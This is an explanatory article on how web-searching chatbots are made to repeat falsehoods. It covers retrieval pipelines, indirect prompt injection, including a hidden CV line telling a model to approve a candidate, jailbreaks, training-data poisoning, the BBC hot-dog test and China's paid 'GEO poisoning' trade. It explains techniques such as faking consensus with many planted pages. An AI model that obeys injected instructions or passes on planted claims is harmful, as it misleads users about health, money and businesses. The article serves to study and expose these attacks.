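# How search-connected chatbots are made to state falsehoods

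## How a chatbot that searches the web builds an answer

A search-connected chatbot is a chatbot or AI search feature that fetches web pages while it answers and writes its reply from them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity do this at least some of the time. So does the AI Overview, the AI-written answer that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Each of them uses a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one).

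The pages these chatbots retrieve come from the open web, where anyone can publish, so outsiders have some influence over the answers. A BBC journalist got chatbots to repeat an invented hot-dog championship just by publishing a page about it on his own website. Others have used this influence for money or propaganda, with quite different techniques. Following one question through the system is the easiest way to see where each technique affects the answer. Companies publish only parts of their designs and the details vary between products, but the main steps are much the same.

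### From the question to a list of pages

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a receptor on some immune cells.

The system first decides whether to search, and usually the model makes that choice from the wording of the request. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, documentation for developers who build on Claude, lists what triggers a search: recent events, current prices, people or organisations whose details may have changed, or an explicit request to look something up. For established facts, mathematics and creative writing, the model answers directly from what it learned in training. The CCR8 question asks for the latest information, so it should trigger a search. Developers can make searches more or less likely through the system instructions, the standing directions that a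 chatbot's operator gives the model before the user speaks.

Models differ widely in how often they search the web. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental-health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their developer interfaces. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of cases and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data in 88.2%, while Perplexity's Sonar, which cannot decline to search, searched every time. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, it still wrote a substantive answer, averaging more than 1,300 characters, with no citations. Google similarly decides whether to show an AI Overview for each query. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

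If the system does search, it rewrites the question. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after the first results, a narrower query about CHS-114, one of the candidate drugs. Saved memories can also shape these queries, so ChatGPT may search for vegan restaurants if the user once mentioned being vegan. Google calls its version query fan-out in its May 2026 guide for site owners, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. A question about fixing a weedy lawn might produce several searches at once, including "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A page that ranks well for any one of these searches may end up in the answer, even though the user typed none of them.

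Next, the system ranks the documents, usually in the two stages that *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) describes. A retriever scores all *N* documents in a collection for relevance to the query, by matching words or meaning. A reranker re-orders the best *n*, and the model receives only the top *k*. A page that drops out at either stage has no effect on the answer, however persuasive its text.

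A web page can easily qualify as a source for a chatbot's answer. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a supporting link in an AI Overview if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a search result. There are no further technical requirements. Google says its AI features rely on its core Search ranking systems, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. The cited domains were, on the whole, more credible than the first-page ones. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors".

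Documents from the US antitrust case against Google describe a lighter search engine for the Gemini models, called FastSearch. According to the court's ruling, as quoted in Search Engine Journal, FastSearch is quicker than Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality. Its underlying ranking method does well on common queries but "can perform poorly for tail queries" (rare ones), according to an exhibit on the US Department of Justice website.

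A false page has the best chance of ranking highly when the query is rare. A data void is a question on which the web has little or no reliable material. A ranking system orders whatever pages exist, so one new page on such a question can go straight to the top because it has so little competition.

### From the pages to the answer

The model may receive only part of a page. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, describe each search result as four fields: an address, a title, a snippet and, where available, the extracted text of the page. For about 30% of the pages in their collection of real results, only the snippet was available because paywalls and anti-scraping measures blocked access to the full text. The model may therefore have only a couple of lines to work from, and a site's owner can influence those lines through the description in the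 page's code.

Some systems condense the material further. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes a design that summarizes each page before the model writes its answer. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write and run code that discards irrelevant results. All of these steps select for relevance, so they can keep a false page if it is about exactly the right subject.

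What survives goes into the context, which is all the text the model has when it writes an answer. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, describe a context made up of a fixed block of instructions, then the user's query, then the retrieved documents, with a request to answer from them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) prints a sample of such instructions from a research system. They require the model to use only the supplied search results, to cite a source after every sentence, and to write as an expert with "an unbiased and journalistic tone". Because the tone is set before any page arrives, the prose will sound equally assured whether or not the page behind it is reliable.

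The model then writes the answer and attaches its citations. Mochizuki and Noguchi represent an answer as sentences *l*<sub>1</sub> to *l*<sub>k</sub>, where each sentence *l*<sub>i</sub> has a set of citations *C*<sub>i</sub> that may be empty. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that 327 cited no source, while the others cited 8.5 on average. Citations were missing most often on high-risk questions, where a mistake would do the most harm (17.6% of Overviews, against 6.4% on low-risk questions).

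Even when an answer includes a citation, the quoted passage may not support the whole claim. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample reply stating that the mathematician Claude Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The system limits the passage attached as evidence to 150 characters, and this one gives the date but ends before any birthplace, so a reader who wants to confirm Petoskey has to open the page. OpenAI advises its users to open the cited pages because citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", but most users probably don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which used searches from March 2025, found that people who saw an AI Overview were less likely to click a result and more likely to end their session there.

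### Instructions and evidence in one stream

When the model starts writing, the operator's rules, the researcher's question and a stranger's web page are all in one continuous sequence of tokens. Developers tag each part to mark its source and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. This works imperfectly. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a passage largely by how it sounds, even when its tag indicates otherwise.

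In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a website form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands apart from data so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation; inside it, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection, and he advises developers to design systems on that assumption.

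Even if the tags worked perfectly, the model would still have difficulty checking whether a claim is true. It can compare the claim only with what it learned in training and the text in its context, and searching again adds more web text. If training covered a subject well, the model may well reject a page that contradicts what it learned. But for an experimental drug or a private individual, it may have learned nothing that a false claim would contradict.

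Agreement between sources is then about the best evidence the chatbot has, but it is easy to fake. Mochizuki and Noguchi review earlier experiments in which researchers put conflicting claims into a document collection. The systems tended to favour the claim supported by more documents, although the minority claim still appeared in some answers. Counting documents is a sensible rule as long as they are independent, but one person can defeat it by publishing three pages under three names.

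### Four ways in

The simplest way to get a false statement out of a chatbot is to ask for one. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its developer's rules, commonly by describing an imaginary scenario in which the bot has no restrictions. A user who only wants a falsehood on the screen can often get it by putting the false premise in the question. He usually knows what he has done, and the person deceived is whoever later sees the screenshot. Someone who asks a loaded question in good faith may be deceived himself. An operator can also write a falsehood into the system instructions, and then every customer may receive it.

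A planted page is a web page that someone publishes so that a chatbot will repeat its false content. According to Mochizuki and Noguchi, the attacker must meet two conditions. The page must rank high enough for the system to retrieve it (the retrieval condition), and the model must then use it in the answer (the generation condition). Earlier research mostly dealt with closed collections that a developer had curated, where it is hard to insert a malicious document. Adding one to the web is trivial, and Mochizuki and Noguchi argue that designers of search-connected chatbots should assume malicious pages are always present.

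Marketers try to meet the same two conditions for ordinary commercial reasons. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. Chen and colleagues credit Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) with formalising the idea. A company with a good product may reasonably want a chatbot to recommend it, so GEO is not dishonest in itself. In its guide, Google dismisses many GEO "hacks" as ineffective and warns that mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate AI responses breaks its spam policy.

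Web pages and other outside content can also contain instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept and gave an early systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They sorted the attacks by how the instructions reach the model: in pages that a search retrieves, emails sent to an AI assistant, text that a user copies from a website and pastes into the chat, or commands hidden in images or code. A link that opens a chatbot with a prompt already filled in is another such route. The paper also sorts the attacks by intended harm, including data theft, fraud and "manipulated content", which covers false answers.

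Their tests included Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. When Bing's sidebar read a web page, instructions hidden from the person viewing that page could change what the chatbot wrote. Such instructions could make a model summarise a document wrongly or withhold particular sources, and sometimes the model ran further searches for evidence to support the planted claim. The *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that most of these experiments were manual, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it succeeded. Models have since become better at resisting the crude versions. When Chen and colleagues tested 13 recent models, hidden commands almost never worked, but fabricated pages that agreed with one another often did.

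Training is the slowest route. Sadeddine and colleagues note that developers train language models mainly on the web, and Google tells site owners that its generative models use crawlable pages "to learn patterns" as well as to support particular answers. If a falsehood is common enough online when a developer collects the data, the model may repeat it months later, without a search or a citation. The 2023 survey also describes a deliberate form, which Yan and colleagues called virtual prompt injection. An attacker tampers with training data so that the finished model behaves as though it had received an instruction that nobody typed. Outsiders can seldom confirm that any of this has happened to a commercial model, because developers rarely publish full details of their training data.

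| Way in | Who acts | Who is deceived | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | The person typing | Usually someone who sees the answer later; sometimes the user | One conversation, unless the chatbot saves the claim to memory |
| False content on a page | Anyone who can publish a page | Every user whose question retrieves it | As long as the page stays in the index and ranks |
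| Instructions hidden in a page or link | The page's author or the link's sender | Users whose chatbot reads the page, or who open the link | One conversation each time; longer if the instruction reaches the chatbot's memory |
| Material absorbed in training | Whoever published the text or tampered with the data | Potentially any user of the model, with or without search | Until the developer corrects or replaces the model |

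Correcting a page does not end the effect immediately. Google says its crawler may take several days to several months to revisit a page, and its index can hold the old version until then. The memory entries in the table come from a warning by Greshake and colleagues that an injected instruction copied into a chatbot's memory could persist from one session to the next.

### Planted falsehoods and hallucinations

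A hallucination is a false statement that the model produces on its own. The model has hallucinated if, for example, the CCR8 answer reports a clinical trial that appears on no page. If the answer instead repeats an invented trial from a planted page, the model has followed its instructions correctly, and the fault lies in the source.

Hallucinations and planted falsehoods call for different tests. Researchers commonly grade cited answers for faithfulness, meaning how accurately the answer reflects the pages it cites. Hallucinations lower that score, but an answer that copies a planted page exactly gets a perfect one. Mochizuki and Noguchi therefore argue that anyone assessing these systems must also look at who published the sources. Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods from the web that nobody planted. Greshake and colleagues mention early search chatbots that cited one another's mistakes.

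When a chatbot cites a source for a false claim, a reader can usually tell which kind of error it is by checking whether the claim appears in the source. Without citations, the reader can't check this, and a falsehood absorbed in training looks the same as a hallucination.

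## The BBC's invented hot-dog champion

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain got a tip from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO, the business of getting pages to rank highly in search results). Ray said many people were changing what AI tools told other users just by publishing articles on their own websites. Germain decided to try it. He told Kendra Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, an episode of a Scientific American podcast, that he thought it might be unethical to call himself the best tech reporter, so he looked for something dumber.

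In February, Germain put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which doesn't get much traffic. This took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. The article ranked technology journalists by their results at the nonexistent 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. Germain gave himself first place, with 7.5 hot dogs. Below himself he listed some real reporters, who had given permission, and some invented ones.

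Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were presenting the ranking as fact, in almost the same words as Germain's page. ChatGPT also repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

The chatbots sometimes said that the story might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to his article, and the chatbots accepted it, according to *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*, Punto Informatico's Italian report on the test. The added sentence came from the man who had invented the contest, so it was no evidence that the contest had happened, and it would probably have made a human fact-checker more suspicious. But the warnings had been intermittent from the start, and the published accounts don't give counts from before and after the change, so it is hard to tell how much difference the sentence made.

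Germain also wrote an article about the best traffic police at hula-hooping, with invented officers, their departments and reasons for their fame. When Pierre-Louis typed the phrase into Google during the interview, the AI Overview listed Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who directed traffic with hoops, and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who could keep three hoops spinning while she worked.

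### Why one page was enough

The hot-dog question was a data void. Gizmodo notes that Google's search-trend line for the topic is flat, meaning hardly anyone had looked it up. Nobody had a reason to write about it either, so the models could not have learned anything about it in training.

Germain's page therefore had no competition in the ranking, and its title nearly matched the question a user would type. The page already listed names in order, with a number next to the winner, so the model could answer by doing little more than rephrasing it.

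There was also nothing online to contradict the page, since nobody had reason to deny the contest before it was invented. A careful reader might have wondered why no newspaper had covered the South Dakota event, but the chatbots mostly didn't treat the absence of other sources as a warning. Relying on one source seems to be common. According to Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă*, a Romanian report on Germain's work, specialists say that chatbots often take information from a single web page, or even a single social media post, and present it as true.

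Germain expects chatbots to do well on a question like "What were Plato's big ideas?", because many sources give the same answer. He trusts them much less on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news. There may be only a few pages about a new or local subject. Plenty of pages recommend products, but many of their writers have something to sell.

### What the test can establish

Germain ran no control condition, and the published accounts don't include how many times he asked each question or how often the false answer didn't appear. But he made up the details himself, so a chatbot that mentions Sergeant Danny Chen and his traffic hoops almost certainly got them from Germain's page, directly or through someone who had copied it. Despite these gaps, the tests show that one new page on a little-visited website can supply the whole answer in a major commercial product within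 a day.

Demonstrations like Germain's can't establish how often a false page gets a chatbot to repeat it. Measuring that takes many questions and repeated trials, which researchers have since run in controlled experiments. The demonstrations also provide little evidence about questions on which a false page has to compete with good ones. Germain's hot-dog article had no competition, whereas thousands of pages already answer a question like "Which retirement account should I choose?"

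The lack of competition also kept the falsehood harmless, because people rarely ask questions that nobody has written about. Someone who wants to mislead many people needs a popular question or a great many obscure ones. But a false answer to an obscure question can still do harm if the question matters a lot to the few people who ask it, such as whether a particular small firm is honest. Punto Informatico raises this concern and cites a Minnesota solar company that sued Google for defamation after AI Overviews said the company was under investigation for deceptive practices. According to the article, however, Google's system had made up both the claim and the supporting citations, so this was a hallucination and not a planted falsehood. A malicious page about a little-known company could do similar damage because, like the hot-dog page, it would have little competition.

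Punto Informatico credits Claude with at least attempting some scrutiny. Gizmodo allows for that but adds that Claude may not have picked up the page as quickly. Claude's result would look the same as good judgement if it hadn't searched, or if its search provider hadn't yet indexed the page. A record of what Claude retrieved would settle the matter, but the published accounts don't include one.

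### The challenger and the correction

After Germain's story came out, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title. As Germain remembers it, she published an article about a later contest in Paris, with herself in first place. But when someone asked the chatbot (Germain couldn't recall whether it was Google's or ChatGPT), it still named him as champion.

Germain's main explanation is that more pages repeated his claim by the time Notopoulos tried: the original article, his BBC report, which repeated it to say it was false, and a few other blog posts. If he is right, the debunking helped the falsehood persist. Notopoulos was also no longer writing into a data void, because Germain's publicity had filled it. But she tried only once, and her attempt could have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as the search index not yet including her page.

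Gizmodo got different answers when it asked the question itself. Google's AI Overview now said that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. When Gizmodo pressed further, the Overview mentioned a "misinformation case" involving a journalist it wouldn't name, and it linked to neither Germain's blog nor his BBC report. ChatGPT first gave a list of hypothetical champions, led by the tech journalist Kara Swisher. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain but attributed the claim to a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his blog post and several follow-ups.

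Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had noticed. They may have, but the new coverage could have changed the answers without any action by Google or OpenAI. The AI Overview referred to "a recent study" in which fabricated blog posts had tricked AI systems into naming a hot-dog champion, which sounds very much like a garbled account of Germain's test. ChatGPT was clearly drawing on the follow-up stories, since it linked to them. If Google had fixed the underlying weakness, Sergeant Chen and the hula-hooping police should have disappeared from the AI Overview too. The hula-hooping police were still there when Pierre-Louis looked, by which time Germain's report had been out long enough for Notopoulos to read it and try her own version.

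The same coverage seems to have sustained the claim that Germain was champion in one test and corrected it in another. Perhaps different lines reached the model in each test. A short extract from the BBC report could easily include the claim and leave out the statement that it is false.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Companies were using the same technique well before Germain tried it, which is why Ray contacted him. Gizmodo lists several examples Germain found. One brand of cannabis gummies got an AI tool to say, falsely, that its products were "free from side effects". When asked for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey or the best companies for gold IRAs (American retirement accounts that hold gold), AI tools gave answers taken directly from press releases for the companies they ranked highest. Germain told Pierre-Louis that in another case, AI-written reviews of a medical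 product relied on a fake study that a company had put online.

A more ordinary version is the "best of" list. A software company, for example, publishes a list of the ten best programs of its kind and puts its own first. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional "Best" Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, examined how often ChatGPT draws on such lists. He works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. One of them tracks how often AI assistants mention a brand, so Ahrefs benefits if customers think these mentions are worth pursuing.

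Allsopp gave ChatGPT 750 prompts asking for recommendations of software, consumer products or marketing and design agencies, and sorted the 26,283 web addresses it used as sources. He categorised recommended brands' own pages by hand. For the more than 10,000 addresses on other sites, he used filters and an OpenAI model, then checked the results in groups. Blog posts listing the "best" of something made up 43.8% of the sources, more than any other type of page. Of 1,100 lists with a clear date of publication or last update, 79.1% were dated 2025 and 26% were dated within the previous two months. About 35% of the cited lists were on sites that score poorly on Ahrefs's measure of authority, which depends on links from other sites.

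Germain misdescribes this finding in the podcast, saying that in about 44% of cases ChatGPT cites a company's own blog post with the company in first place. The 43.8% is a share of all sources, and it includes lists by magazines, bloggers and anyone else. Allsopp separately reports that ChatGPT recommended a brand and used a list from that brand's own website in 34% of software prompts, 17.2% of agency prompts and 4% of product prompts. Even these figures may slightly overstate how often ChatGPT used a list in which a company ranked itself first, because a few companies put themselves lower. DoorLoop, which makes software for managing rental property, ranked itself seventh.

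Allsopp's data can't show whether the lists cause the recommendations. He asked for the best of something, so pages with "best" in the title were bound to do well. He found that ChatGPT tended to recommend brands near the top of the lists it used, but a good product might earn both a high place and a recommendation. His count of companies' own lists covers only brands that ChatGPT recommended, so it leaves out every company that ranked itself first and wasn't recommended. Allsopp says early on that the correlation doesn't settle whether companies should publish these lists, but he ends by concluding that agencies and software companies should.

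His colleague Makosiewicz (2026), in *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires (AI SEO Experiment)*, came closer to testing cause and effect. Ahrefs published 34 pages on five websites to promote its new conference, Ahrefs Evolve, and its AI-tracking product, Brand Radar. Makosiewicz collected 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, starting six days before the first pages appeared and continuing until the end of May 2026.

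The pages got the conference mentioned more often. It appeared in 72 combinations of question and assistant where it had been absent before, and 82% of these new mentions were in answers that cited one of Ahrefs's pages. For the established product, Makosiewicz counted any mention of the Ahrefs name, and only 6% of the new mentions were in answers that cited one of the pages. Other people had already written plenty about Ahrefs, so a few more pages made little difference. This fits the explanation for the hot-dog result, and here the same company owned both the little-covered subject and the well-covered one.

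The effect also varied greatly by question and assistant. Evolve appeared in 66.4% of answers about the best SEO conferences but only 15.8% of those about the best marketing conferences, a broader field with more competitors. For the same query, Copilot went from almost never naming it to naming it in 65% of answers in May, while Perplexity barely changed and ChatGPT never named it. Evolve is a real conference, so it will have had other publicity, and Makosiewicz had no similar event without planted pages to compare it with. The citations make it likely that the planted pages caused much of the increase in mentions, but the exact share is unknown.

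The lists can also backfire on the companies that publish them. Of the answers that cited a page promoting the conference, 43% didn't mention the conference and often recommended a rival from the same page. When an assistant retrieved such a page but didn't cite it, 74% of the answers didn't mention the conference. Makosiewicz says Ray had seen the same thing in AI Overviews, which often cited a company's list but recommended someone else. Counting every citation of a self-ranking list as a successful manipulation would therefore be a mistake, and an easy one to make when reading Allsopp's numbers.

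The citations also change from day to day. In about a quarter of cases, an assistant cited a page once for a given question and never again. Between its first and last citations, a page appeared on only about a third of the days when it could have. Anyone who checks a chatbot's answer only once, as most of the journalists in this story did, may see an answer that isn't typical.

### The companies' replies and the BBC's follow-up

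According to Germain, Google and OpenAI told him in February that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He partly believes them, because bad answers hurt their business. Many of the critics he interviewed think the companies have done too little about a predictable weakness. He also sees some hope in US law. Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but an AI-written answer comes from the company itself, so the company might be liable for it.

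The BBC returned to the subject in May 2026. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* reports that by then Germain had found ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews giving biased answers about health and personal finance. According to Jurnalul, some people were publishing articles that played down the risks of health supplements, and others were influencing what chatbots said about pensions and investments. These examples matter more than the hot dogs because people do ask such questions, and the answers can cost them money or harm their health. But they are still individual cases, chosen because the manipulation worked.

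Ray worries in the follow-up that an AI answer doesn't prompt users to compare sources the way a page of links did. A user who saw ten results could at least notice that one came from the company selling the product. Now the user gets a single answer and, she warns, tends to believe it without checking.

Google reworded its spam policy that month to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. ForkLog presents this as a response to Germain's experiment, but eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports Google's statement that the new wording only clarifies rules it was already enforcing. If so, those rules were in force in February, when Germain's page reached the AI Overview in less than a day.

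## The Apollo-9 fitness band and paid manipulation

Germain wrote his false page himself, but businesses in China can buy software that writes and publishes such pages for them. The state broadcaster CCTV showed this software in use on 15 March 2026, during its annual World Consumer Rights Day gala, which exposes companies that cheat their customers.

According to 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, which carries CCTV's text, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimisation System from a shopping site. He made up a fitness band, the Apollo-9, and typed in its features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life. Liqing soon produced more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer comments and a score ranking the band first in its industry. It then opened blogging accounts he had set up beforehand, filled in the titles, text and pictures,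 and published two of the articles.

Two hours later the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented features and said the band would suit older people and anyone interested in health. Its source was one of the articles from that morning.

The insider told CCTV that the best results require many articles from different angles, so that the model can cross-check them. Over three days he used Liqing to publish eleven articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". When he then asked chatbots for smart health bands without naming the Apollo-9, two recommended it near the top of their lists.

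Other reports combine these stages. Cheng (2026) says in the China Daily article *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that two models recommended the band within hours of more than a dozen articles being published. 聯合新聞網's *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料* adds the eleven articles to the first two, for a total of thirteen, but CCTV's wording doesn't make clear whether the eleven include the first two. China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, describes this kind of poisoning as embedding hidden instructions, but CCTV's account mentions only ordinary articles that anyone could read.

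CCTV didn't name the chatbots or disclose how many it had asked. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's core reasoning. Alibaba's answer doesn't address the problem, because a planted page can mislead a chatbot without changing the model. It isn't certain that the companies gave these answers. 世界新聞網's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* has similar replies from Doubao and Qwen, plus one from DeepSeek that refers to itself "as an AI model", so some reporters may have asked the chatbots instead of the companies.

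Some chatbots seem to have kept recommending the band after the broadcast. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported on 19 March that an unnamed chatbot had been recommending it over the past week, and The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, says some chatbots still did so a day after the exposure. Later the chatbots correctly called the Apollo-9 a fake. A post on the personal site aritang plausibly attributes this to the news coverage, by then the main source on the subject. The same post says that a creator on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, fooled the models again the day after the gala with a different invented product. If so, the models' ability to recognise the Apollo-9 as a fake did not extend to that product.

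### Many pages from one author

When the insider asked about the Apollo-9 by name, there were no competing pages, as in the hot-dog test. The answer to the request for smart health bands was much harder to manipulate, because real manufacturers sell such bands and real reviewers write about them. Many shoppers make the same request.

The insider's advice about varied angles suggests one way the band got past that competition. Suppose a reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good band as a bad one. One favourable review then triples the odds that the band is good, and eleven independent ones multiply the odds by 3<sup>11</sup>, or about 177,000. If one person wrote all eleven, the last ten add nothing. If he would have praised the band whatever it was like, even the first shouldn't change the odds. A chatbot that treats eleven pages from one author as eleven independent opinions overcounts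 the evidence, even though it doesn't calculate these odds.

In 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, compares the effect to giving the model a doctored reference room. If a claim appears many times, in a tidy format and from what look like many sources, the model can easily present it as a consensus. GEO providers rely on this. One told CCTV that the job is to complete the "chain of evidence" so that a model comparing several sources will put the client first.

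Writing the eleven articles as expert reviews, rankings and a user review makes them look more independent than eleven copies of one text would. It also makes them harder to catch with a filter that only looks for duplicates.

The demonstration can't confirm that agreement between the pages caused the different result, though. Eleven articles also have more chances than two to appear in the search results, and a page that ranks fitness bands closely matches a request to recommend one. CCTV doesn't report anyone making the general request while only the first two articles were online. Controlled experiments that vary the number of false pages can better separate these explanations.

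Asking a second chatbot may not help the user much either, because both may draw on the same planted articles. For the 21st Century Business Herald report *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*, 陈 (2026) obtained documents from two leading GEO agencies showing that the models' citations are concentrated on a few platforms where almost anyone can post, including Douyin, Toutiao, Baijiahao and Bilibili. The report also describes a September 2025 test of ten Chinese AI tools by the Nandu Big Data Research Institute, in which several tools kept recommending the same brands and their sources overlapped heavily.

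Other journalists have got results similar to those in CCTV's made-for-television demonstration. In February, 浙江法治报's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) reported that a journalist had made up a smart cup called Quanjiade, a pun on "all fake". Within hours, several mainstream chatbots were recommending it and false online-shop prices for it had appeared.

### What the trade sells

A reporter for The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, tested a commercial provider by paying 100 yuan (about $14) for a trial and supplying AI-generated photographs and details of an invented cosmetic clinic. Half a day later, according to 星岛头条's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026), a mainstream chatbot ranked the clinic first among reliable clinics in one district of Wuxi. It described the clinic as dating from 2004 and fully qualified for advanced surgery.

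The reporter then posed as the maker of a heart supplement for older people, a business that had closed and had no licence. Less than four hours after payment, a chatbot ranked it above well-known brands such as Swisse. A false answer can do far more harm to people choosing a surgeon or a heart remedy than to people choosing a fitness band.

Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital-industry association in Beijing, described a typical job to Beijing Youth Daily. The provider and client choose which chatbots to target, then list the questions customers are likely to ask, from brand names to particular functions. The provider collects the company's materials, plans articles and decides where to publish them. It asks the chatbots the same questions before and after, and counts the job as basically done if the brand now appears. Makosiewicz found that chatbots' citations change a lot from day to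 day, so this is a weak test.

Prices vary widely. The Shanghai news site Sixth Tone found three-month subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites for 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project. The Paper's investigation found monthly packages for around 1,000 yuan and yearly ones for up to tens of thousands. Li, who runs the company behind Liqing, told CCTV that websites charge a few dozen yuan to publish each of the articles, and that some publish hundreds a day.

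One provider, a Mr Wang, told CCTV that his company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. A firm in Jiangsu province told The Paper that it signed 20 to 30 brands a day. These are sales claims that nobody appears to have checked. Mr Wang also said that his company has to keep publishing because the models' algorithms change every week and rankings shift with them. Those shifts cast doubt on his promise of a top-three place, but they also give clients a reason to keep paying.

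Li agreed that poisoning was bad but said that every business liked it and hoped to carry on while others refrained. He also said that a company unable to improve its own position could pay to smear a rival.

Nobody seems to know how big the business is. For 2025, the research firm Analysys put the Chinese GEO market at about 250 million yuan, according to MGR Online, a Thai news site. Another firm, iiMedia, put it at 34.9 billion, about 140 times as much, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. All the firms expect rapid growth. For 2026, Analysys forecasts 3 billion yuan, Frost & Sullivan more than 18 billion and iiMedia 94.2 billion. The firms are presumably counting different things, and their totals include honest GEO as well as fraud, so they don't measure how much manipulation takes place.

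### Pledges and fines

The industry had promised good conduct before the gala. The 21st Century Business Herald reports that 14 companies launched a China GEO development initiative in November 2025, and that ten signed a safety commitment from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance in February 2026. CAICT began its first evaluation of GEO services against basic requirements in March. Several more companies published statements the day after the broadcast. One, ABKE, said it did not offer services such as "brainwashing AI" or rankings within a week.

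Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had never stopped and that the exposure had made it better known. But some providers had changed how they advertised it, from "making models recommend a product" to "source management" or more accurate "brand perception".

China had no regulations specifically for GEO at the time of the broadcast. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation launched an emergency response to the whole gala, which also covered matters such as food safety. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* (数据猿) reports that the Ministry of State Security later warned that hostile foreign forces were using GEO to spread rumours. China Media Project accepts that the harm to consumers is real but argues that Chinese officials also use the language of poisoning to justify political control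 over AI output.

Local regulators have since fined at least two providers 50,000 yuan each, according to IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*. In June, the authority in Beijing's Chaoyang district announced a case against a company that had published invented figures about itself on its website, including a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. In the Shenzhen case, reported in October, a small company had tested chatbots to learn what they tended to cite, then made up industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator treated this as false advertising under existing competition law. The fine is roughly what one large client might pay for a year's service, so it may not deter a busy provider.

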